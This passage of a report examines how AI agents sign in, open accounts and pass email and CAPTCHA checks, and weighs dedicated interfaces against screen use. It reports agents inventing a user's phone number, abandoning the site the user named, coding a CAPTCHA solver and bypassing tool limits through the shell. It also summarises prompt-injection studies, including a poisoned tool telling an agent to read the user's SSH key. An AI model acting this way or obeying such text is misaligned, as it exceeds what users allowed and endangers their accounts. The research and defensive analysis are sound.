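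Claude succeeded in 20% of attempts on the simpler sites and 12% on those with email verification. Simular.ai, an agent that operates a real browser, succeeded in 63% on the simpler sites and 70% on those with email verification. Each score is based on at most 30 attempts, which gives Simular.ai's scores a standard error of eight or nine points, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

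The scores also cover more than signing in, because the agent had to extract the right content and save it in a file. The Claude model was 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Some agents could sign in to protected sites even then, but the results are a poor guide to how often current agents succeed.

Current models seem to have little trouble with login forms. In the legitimate directed cases of CredLeakBench, the seven models submitted a form between 86% and almost 100% of the time. Those pages were simulations with no defences against automated visitors, so on live sites, blocking, CAPTCHAs and extra checks are probably bigger obstacles than typing a password.

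Email verification also gave the agents more access than the task required. The prompt for Expedia, a travel site, instructed the agent to sign in to Gmail with the same address and password, find the six-digit code and copy it back, which meant the agent had the password to a mailbox.

### Does safe sign-in require a dedicated interface?

The choice between a web page and an API has little effect on whether the model can see a password or token. 1Password can sign Claude in through an ordinary web form without showing it the password, while a terminal agent with a dedicated API may be able to print its token. Dedicated tools can also depend on a browser session. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes tools that a website provides for ChatGPT to use within the user's signed-in session.

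The same separation works for payments. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which gives the checkout a substitute payment credential after the user approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

Dedicated interfaces make it easier to give an agent less access than its user has. An OAuth token can let an agent read files but not change them, while a browser session usually carries all the user's permissions. But an organisation can get a similar result on an ordinary website by giving the agent its own account with fewer permissions.

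Access to the user's inbox may be the riskiest to share, because many services email password-reset links and sign-in codes. An agent that can read those emails may be able to get into accounts without having been given their passwords.

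## Can an agent open an account by itself, including the email check?

Agents have opened accounts on live websites through the same pages that people use, and the email check doesn't require a dedicated interface. Their success rate on that check is unknown because no current benchmark seems to report it separately. Websites also deliberately make it hard for software to register, which causes many sign-ups to fail.

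### From the form to the code

Suppose a user asks an agent to register on a scheduling website so they can arrange a meeting. The agent fills in the sign-up form with a name, an email address and a new password, then submits it. The site emails that address a code to type in or a link to click. Entering the code or clicking the link shows that whoever filled in the form can also read the inbox.

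The agent has to open the inbox, wait for the message and find it among the others. Then it has to return to the form and type the code. Nylas, which sells email software to developers, points out in its guide to automated sign-ups that emailed codes work only once and expire quickly. An agent that requests a second code before the first arrives may type the wrong one.

An agent can get the emailed code in at least three ways. A screen agent can open webmail, click on the message and read the code from a screenshot. An agent with a mail API can request the text of the newest message. A terminal agent can run a command-line mail program that prints the message. The website receives the same code in all three cases.

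The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents with their own computers pursue goals such as raising money for charity, has used two of these routes. Most of its agents can open Gmail on the screen. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so the staff wrote a script that lets it use Gmail from the shell. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that the model manages pretty well, though it sometimes asks other agents to do graphical tasks for it.

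An agent can complete the email check without a dedicated mail tool, but the tool can save steps. A developer could also make the check safer by restricting the tool to messages from the site where the agent is registering, which would be hard to do with ordinary webmail.

### The agent's own inbox or the user's

An agent with its own inbox can receive verification codes without access to the user's private mail. Nylas recommends limiting what such an inbox can send and revoking the agent's access when it is no longer in use. The company sells these inboxes, but the advice is sensible whichever provider is used.

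The user's inbox holds old bills, private messages and password-reset links, and anyone can send mail to it. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes attacks in which an incoming email contains instructions for the agent to find stored billing information and forward it, or to send a phishing link to one of the user's contacts. An agent's own inbox can receive the same email, but it holds much less to steal.

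A separate inbox has drawbacks too. Whoever controls it can usually reset the passwords of accounts opened with it, so a user who deletes the inbox may be unable to recover those accounts. Some services reject addresses from throwaway email providers. In *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites in Europe, all three companies that offered email checks rejected disposable addresses. They didn't accept the researchers' personal addresses either, so the study doesn't show that such services can reliably tell disposable addresses from personal ones.

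### Sign-ups on live websites

The most direct evidence comes from *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites, including ordering groceries, applying for jobs and creating a poll. Every run started with a fresh browser, a new email address and a file of details about an invented user. The instructions allowed the agent to create accounts and receive mail, but it had to do everything in the browser.

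The researchers' software blocked the final request of each task to avoid placing real orders. A language model then compared the agent's run with a person's run on the same task. If a task required an emailed code and the agent didn't use its inbox, the agent failed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. These figures measure completion of whole tasks, not just sign-ups, so an agent could also fail by adding the wrong box of chicken nuggets to an order. The researchers don't report how many runs needed an emailed code or how many got past that step.

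Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and labelled the causes. Eight involved a defence against automated visitors, and in five the agent got stuck while logging in or signing up. In one of those five, it entered an email address on the grocery site Instacart and went no further. The label for these five doesn't show whether the agent couldn't find a code or never received one, or whether it was using a new account or an existing one.

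The researchers also inspected 40 tasks that were especially hard for the models. Some, including tasks on the project tracker Asana and the publishing platform Ghost, stopped when the site demanded a one-time code, email verification or stored payment details. So email checks sometimes stop agents, but these failures also include missing payment details, and we can't calculate a rate from them either.

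Other sign-ups worked, including one on the scheduling site Doodle, where the agent had to propose four meeting times and invite four people. Qwen 3.5 entered the times, created an account and submitted the poll in about four and a half minutes. The other two models failed for reasons unrelated to opening an account: GPT-5.4 got stuck on the calendar and gave up, and Gemini 3 Flash repeated an invalid command until its time ran out.

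Speed probably isn't the main obstacle. Agents in *ClawBench* took about 16 seconds between clicks, compared with six for people. At that pace, an agent that needs ten clicks to fetch a code and return would take less than three minutes, before many codes expire. Those codes could still expire if the agent first spends several minutes looking in the wrong place.

Developers have released stronger models since the April 2026 test. These models may well be better at signing up for accounts, but their higher scores on other benchmarks don't show how much better.

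### Accounts in the AI Village

The AI Village has run since April 2025, so it provides a longer record of agents trying to open accounts, though it isn't a controlled test. Its staff give each new agent a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail, and a GitHub account. Binksmith reports that some agents then used "Sign in with Google" to join Twitter, the newsletter platform Substack, and Printful, which prints and ships merchandise.

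Those are real accounts on real services, but a service often doesn't need to send a code when someone signs in with Google, because Google can confirm the email address. People had also set up a working mailbox for the agents beforehand, as in *ClawBench*. Neither source tests whether an agent can get its first mailbox without help.

Early agents failed for several different reasons. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that in spring 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a Twitter account, while GPT-4.1 started to create one and gave up. This looks like a difference in ability, although human viewers could advise the agents in the group chat, so Claude may have had help. The Claude models also refused to tick a box labelled "I am not a robot". Reddit suspended OpenAI's o1 for being a bot, which more accurate clicking would not have prevented.

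A chess tournament in December 2025 shows how much help agents could still need to open an account. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, a summary that was written by a language model and may contain errors, describes the agents registering on the chess site Lichess. A staff member repeatedly solved CAPTCHAs for them. GPT-5 still couldn't sign in because the emails with its sign-in links never arrived, and it played no games that week. The summary doesn't establish whether the agent made a mistake or the messages failed for a reason outside its control.

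DeepSeek-V3.2 couldn't use Lichess's graphical pages, so Gemini 2.5 Pro created an account for it and generated an access token. The token was invalid, and the staff eventually supplied a working one. Once the agents had accounts, Lichess's API made the game much easier to play. Claude Opus 4.5 made 8 moves through the page and had made 91 in all by the end, most of them through the API. But it still had to sign up for an account before it could create a token.

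Staff had closed the group chat to viewers in August 2025, so later agents worked with much less human help. By 2026 they were also joining services meant for agents. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments (Tekofsky, 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*). Opus wasn't trying to do harm, but a site for people would have good reason to limit such an account.

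### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. A site may require one before it sends the email code or after the agent enters the code.

In *ClawBench*, some agents were willing to attempt CAPTCHAs but handled them badly. Sonnet 4.6 spent part of a run on the document editor Overleaf trying to write a program to solve one instead of doing the user's task. GLM-5 couldn't get past the check on the property site Zillow, so it went to a different rental site, although the user had named Zillow. It didn't submit an application on either site.

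The benchmark counts an unsolved CAPTCHA as a failure, even when the agent stops and asks the user to complete it, which may be what the user or the website's operator would want.

*HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) measures this ability on its own, using a benchmark of ten kinds of interactive puzzle. Working as screen agents, the models had to do tasks such as copying distorted text, dragging a slider into place, clicking icons in a given order and restoring scrambled tiles.

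The researchers tested eight models on clean pages and on pages cluttered with irrelevant or misleading material. Five kinds of puzzle also had harder versions. For eight kinds, the researchers added a stricter test in which a correct answer counted only if the agent's recorded actions also fitted the puzzle's rules. These are average success rates:

| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Eight puzzles, answer only | Eight puzzles, answer and actions |
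|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
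| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

Distorted-text puzzles no longer separate people from the better models. Five of the eight models solved at least 97% of them on clean pages. Clicking icons in the right order was much harder, and even Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5% of the time.

The harder puzzles come in only five kinds, so the fairest comparison is with the ordinary versions of the same five. Opus averaged about 98% on the ordinary versions and 62% on the harder ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 79% to 37%.

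Checking the actions made an even bigger difference for some models. Opus restored 96.5% of the scrambled tile pictures when only the answer counted, but none when its actions also had to pass. Gemini's score fell less, and it moved into first place. A model can evidently reach the right answer without solving the puzzle the way the test requires.

Small differences in the table probably mean little. For example, Qwen-Max scored higher on the stricter test than on the ordinary one, even though adding a requirement can't raise the success rate of the same runs. GPT-5.4 also did slightly better on cluttered pages than on clean ones.

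Song and colleagues conclude that agents aren't yet reliable substitutes for people at these checks. That conclusion was fair for the models they tested, which date from early 2026 or before. Their puzzles ran in a simulator that doesn't reproduce the full bot detection of a commercial service, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would get through a real sign-up page. An agent could solve the puzzle and still fail there, or never receive a puzzle.

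### Checks without a puzzle

Many sites now check in the background whether a visitor is a bot. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found at least one of four common bot-detection services on 35,786 popular websites. Of those sites, 67% used a service that assigns a risk score without showing a puzzle. In the paper's tests of eight browser agents, such background checks were a bigger obstacle than puzzles.

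An agent rejected in this way may have filled in every field correctly. Unless the site explains the rejection, a researcher who sees only the failed sign-up could easily mistake the site's deliberate barrier for poor computer use by the agent.

Defences also vary in how much they stop. From January to May 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues tested whether six web agents could submit a three-field form on test sites with different protections (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Some agents got past every protection tested, but the researchers could distinguish all six from human visitors. Attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to recognise.

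A site may be able to identify an agent that its current defences let through. The site's owner then has to decide whether to admit the agent, depending on what it is doing and for whom. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes that websites verify that a language model is taking part in a visit, so that they can admit agents acting for users while limiting large-scale scripted abuse.

### Phone numbers and identity documents

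An agent can type a texted code as easily as an emailed one, but it also needs a phone number that the service accepts. Anthropic, for example, requires everyone who creates a Claude account to enter a six-digit code sent by text message, which it says helps prevent spam and abuse. The company doesn't accept landlines, internet phone numbers or numbers created with apps.

Services can also limit how many accounts share a phone number. In an example OpenAI gives, someone who has already verified three accounts with one number is blocked from opening a fourth. Such a limit also affects people who open many accounts by hand, but it matters more for an agent, which can fill in forms all day.

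*ClawBench* provides little evidence about these checks. Zhang and colleagues removed tasks that required a phone code or a government identity document. If a site unexpectedly asked for a phone number, the agent could still pass by doing everything correctly up to that point. The scores therefore count some unfinished sign-ups as passes.

While filling in a form for the charity Make-A-Wish, Sonnet 4.6 invented a phone number when the user's file didn't include one. The language model that scored the run identified the number as made up but still passed the task. On a real account, the user could later be locked out, or a stranger could receive their verification codes.

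When a service texts a code to the user's own phone, the user can type it in and let the agent continue. An identity check requires more, because the service needs evidence of who is responsible for the account. An agent has no passport, so the user has to take part whether the agent works through a screen, a terminal or an API.

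## If agents can manage without dedicated interfaces, why build them?

Even when an agent could do a job through the screen, a dedicated interface can make the job faster and give a company more control over what the agent does. The interface doesn't protect the agent from hidden instructions, which attackers can put in tool descriptions as well as on web pages. Somebody also has to build and maintain it, and the savings may go to someone else.

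### Why clicking takes time

After each action, a screen agent waits for the program to respond, gets a screenshot, and waits again while the model decides what to do next. If a task takes *n* of these rounds, each with *m* seconds of model time and *d* seconds for the action and screenshot, the total time is:

*T = n(m + d)*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task takes 20 clicks, and that each click takes the model 5 seconds to plan and another 2.5 seconds for the action and screenshot. The task takes 150 seconds. Making the actions and screenshots instant would save 50 seconds. Sending four clicks at a time would cut the total to 37.5 seconds, if the model can plan four clicks as quickly as one. A tool that did the whole job in one call might take 6 seconds.

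Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, timed real screen agents on identical virtual machines. The clock started when the agent received its instruction and ran until it stopped or reached a limit. To save money, the researchers chose 50 OSWorld tasks and 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that rank models in nearly the same order as larger sets. These are averages per task, and the scores include partial credit:

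| Model and reasoning effort | OSWorld score | Time | Cost | OSWorld 2.0 score | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 | 68.2% | 904 s | $6.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 | 76.9% | 1,237 s | $8.18 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 | 52.1% | 1,386 s | $10.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 | 59.9% | 2,052 s | $2.91 |
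| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 | 28.5% | 4,825 s | $5.63 |

People take about 112 seconds per task on the original OSWorld, according to published figures, so the fastest good agents are roughly as quick as a person on short tasks. The comparison is loose because the human figure covers all 369 original tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours. Astra stopped much sooner, after 15 to 21 minutes on average, but left some of the work undone.

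Most of an agent's time is spent waiting for the model. At low effort, Astra sent about six batches of actions per OSWorld task. Each batch took about 13 seconds of model time and a little over two seconds for the actions and screenshot. When the researchers cut the time for actions and the screenshot to a few hundredths of a second, the average task time rose from 90 seconds to 99. Screenshots now arrived before programs had reacted. In one run, the agent opened the Save As dialog, got a screenshot that didn't show it, and asked for another almost six seconds later.

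Reducing the number of rounds worked better. Astra at extra-high effort took 183 seconds per task when it could send only one action at a time and 127 seconds when it could send several, and its score was the same. In a task to tidy up film titles in a spreadsheet, one run entered formulas for successive rows and took 97 seconds. Another selected all the rows, filled them with one formula and took 40 seconds.

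A dedicated tool can make that shorter route available every time. Aggarwal and colleagues timed only screen agents, so their results don't show how much time a tool would save. In the simulated shops, agents that used MCP took about a fifth as long as agents that browsed the pages. The time saved matters when a customer is waiting for an answer, but much less when a job runs overnight.

### Limiting what an agent can do

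Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. If the agent uses the staff website, it can do whatever the staff account allows, which might include changing prices or reading every customer's address. The shop could instead build a tool called `refund_order` that takes an order number and an amount. The server behind it can reject any refund larger than the original payment and hold anything over $100 until a manager approves it. The agent can't change prices because it has no tool for that.

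Ordinary code enforces these limits, so they still apply if the model misunderstands the customer or an attacker tricks the model. The shop doesn't have to rely on the model to follow an instruction such as "never refund more than $100".

The tool also makes records easier to use. Its log can list each refund's order, amount, time and responsible agent, so a manager can add up the refunds an agent made last week. A screen agent's log of the same refund may contain a click at [512, 742] and a screenshot. The shop's database will still record the refund, but possibly under the name of the employee whose account the agent used.

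Asking for approval is harder when an agent works through a screen, for the same reason. A harness can pause every call to `refund_order`, but it can pause the click that issues a refund only if it can detect what the button does. Shell commands are easier to check because they are readable text, though one command can run a script that makes fifty changes.

The limits fail if the agent has another way to act. In the ServiceNow and GitHub experiments, agents sometimes got around their MCP tools by running their own code or using the shell. A company that wants to limit an agent through its tools has to remove the agent's other ways to act.

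Control also conflicts with coverage. The single API tool that did so well on ServiceNow accepted any request, including harmful ones. A company could compromise by checking each request before it goes through, which is still easier than interpreting clicks. For example, it could let the agent read any record but block deletions.

A restricted staff account could also stop a screen agent from changing prices, but the account can have a $100 limit only if the shop's software offers one.

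### Hidden instructions in pages and tools

Prompt injection works because a model reads its user's instructions and a stranger's text in the same context and may obey both. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 32,000 injections from live websites that a browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. When replayed on test agents, these attacks succeeded in only a few percent of tasks.

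The researchers then used two models to improve the attacks. After each failure, one examined why the agent hadn't obeyed, and the other rewrote the injection for another attempt. The rewritten attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average and up to 95% against one agent. An attacker usually can't restart a stranger's agent and try again, but could practise on a copy of the same agent.

Filtering out suspicious pages helps, but filters also flag some clean ones. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to detect injections, it wrongly flagged about one clean page in seven. Small detectors that they trained to do this wrongly flagged between 1% and 7% of clean pages. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but still followed it while doing a task. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes a browser agent and so has an interest in good results for filters,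 but the success of the rewritten attacks reflects poorly on browser agents.

MCP gives attackers another place to put instructions. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called `security_check` whose description tells the agent to read the user's private SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers, before doing anything with files. When the user asks the agent to create a document, the agent first opens the key with its normal file-reading tool. It never calls `security_check`, so the malicious tool doesn't appear in a log of tool calls.

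Attacks of this kind on 45 real MCP servers succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, but the models tested are now old. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026. The success rate ranged from 4.6% to 24.1% across six of its harnesses, even though the models got the same tool definitions and system prompts, so the harness seems to affect safety as well as cost.

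Skills carry the same risk. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried hand-written web-page attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all 140 multi-step attempts failed. But when the malicious instructions were in a skill for a coding agent, the same models followed them up to 100% of the time. Saban attributes this to developers training models to resist attacks mainly in the browser, where attacks are most common. The attacks that Chen and colleagues adapted show that even this resistance has limits.

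No study here compares the same attack delivered through a page and through a tool with everything else held constant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports on a competition with 464 participants and 13 models, mostly from 2025. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called tools, 3.1% against screen agents and 2.5% against coding agents. However, the scenarios differed across agent types, and participants chose which models to attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded more often against screen agents (16.2%) than against agents that called tools (8.9%).

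There is little reason to expect tool output to be safer to read than a web page. A tool that fetches a GitHub issue returns whatever a stranger wrote in it, just as the web page does. Poisoning a tool description is harder than posting a malicious comment, which anyone can do on many websites, because the attacker has to get the user to connect to a malicious server or take over a trusted one. Narrow tools can limit the damage from a successful attack, since an agent that can only read issues can't email their contents to anyone.

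### Does the website have to agree?

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and ignored requests to stop. In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon. According to The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, she found strong evidence that the agent entered accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's.

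On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The court decided that Perplexity probably hadn't broken the federal law against computer hacking, because Comet needs the customer's direction to use Amazon's site, so the customer was the one accessing it. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

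The court overturned a temporary ban on Perplexity's shopping agent and found that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim, but the lawsuit can continue, as Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. Losing the ban also doesn't oblige Amazon to help agents, and it can presumably still try to detect and block them.

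Amazon may also have commercial reasons to object. Perplexity argued that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site. A shop that earns money from advertising might prefer to keep agents out, or to admit them only through an interface it controls.

A website can offer such an interface through WebMCP. The site registers JavaScript functions as tools, which an agent in the visitor's browser can call instead of clicking. An airline, for example, could offer a flight-search function that runs the same code as its search form. *WebMCP* is a draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, edited by staff of Microsoft and Google, and is not on the World Wide Web Consortium's standards track.

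Google's Chrome team released an early preview in February 2026, according to the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group. That spring, web-platform-dx's *navigator.modelContext* put its use at about 0.000% of page loads. By June, web-platform-dx's *document.modelContext* still listed no browser with support, and at least one browser maker opposed it. Because these figures describe an experiment, they are weak evidence of how many sites would adopt a finished version.

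Tools from a website can be malicious too. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two attacks on weaknesses in the protocol led agents to call a malicious tool 94% and 100% of the time on average. Five other attacks, which relied on how the attacker presented the tool, did so between 0% and 59% of the time on average.

An agent can also identify itself without a new interface. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, who work at Cloudflare and Google, proposed that automated visitors sign their requests. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is now drafting the details in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026):

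1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a standard web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and adds a header that shows the website where to find the public one.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature, which only someone with the private key could have made.

This works on ordinary web pages and would let a shop distinguish a known company's agent from an anonymous bot. But a valid signature doesn't prove that a customer asked for the purchase or that the agent will behave well. The shop can still turn the agent away, so a company that expects to be blocked has a reason not to sign.

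### Who builds and maintains the interfaces?

Wang and colleagues reported tens of thousands of MCP servers within a year of the protocol's launch, based on an online directory. That count doesn't show how many popular services have a server, who maintains each one, or how well it works. The limited evidence on quality is not encouraging, since the GitHub and ServiceNow catalogues both left out many operations.

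Whether an MCP server is worth building depends partly on how often agents will use it. If it costs *C* dollars a year to build and maintain and saves *s* dollars per completed task, it pays for itself after *C/s* tasks a year. In the simulated shops, a completed task cost about 47 cents less through MCP than through web pages. At that saving, agents would have to complete about 21,000 tasks a year to cover a server that cost $10,000 a year. A large retailer might get that many in a day, while a dentist with an online booking page never would.

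The dentist would also be paying for savings that go to patients or to the companies that run the patients' agents. A company that sells booking software to thousands of dentists is in a better position, because it can build one server for all of them and charge for it.

The booking page needs maintenance too, but the dentist already pays for that. If the page breaks, patients will call to complain. A server that only a few agents use could stay broken for months before anyone noticed.

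Dedicated interfaces are therefore most worth building for jobs that agents do very often, or where a mistake could be expensive. A bank that lets agents make payments would want a limit that holds even when the model is wrong. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the bank would still need the limit for the remaining mistakes and for attackers who find wording that tricks the model.

The best case for having agents use ordinary pages is that whoever designs the tools also decides what agents can't do. A phone company might offer a tool for upgrading a contract but none for cancelling it, while an agent that can use the company's website can do both, just as customers can. The Ninth Circuit made a related point in August, writing that banning Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court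 Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The user can also watch the agent work on a familiar page and take over if it goes wrong. And each improvement in how models use screens helps with every website, including those whose owners will never build anything for agents.
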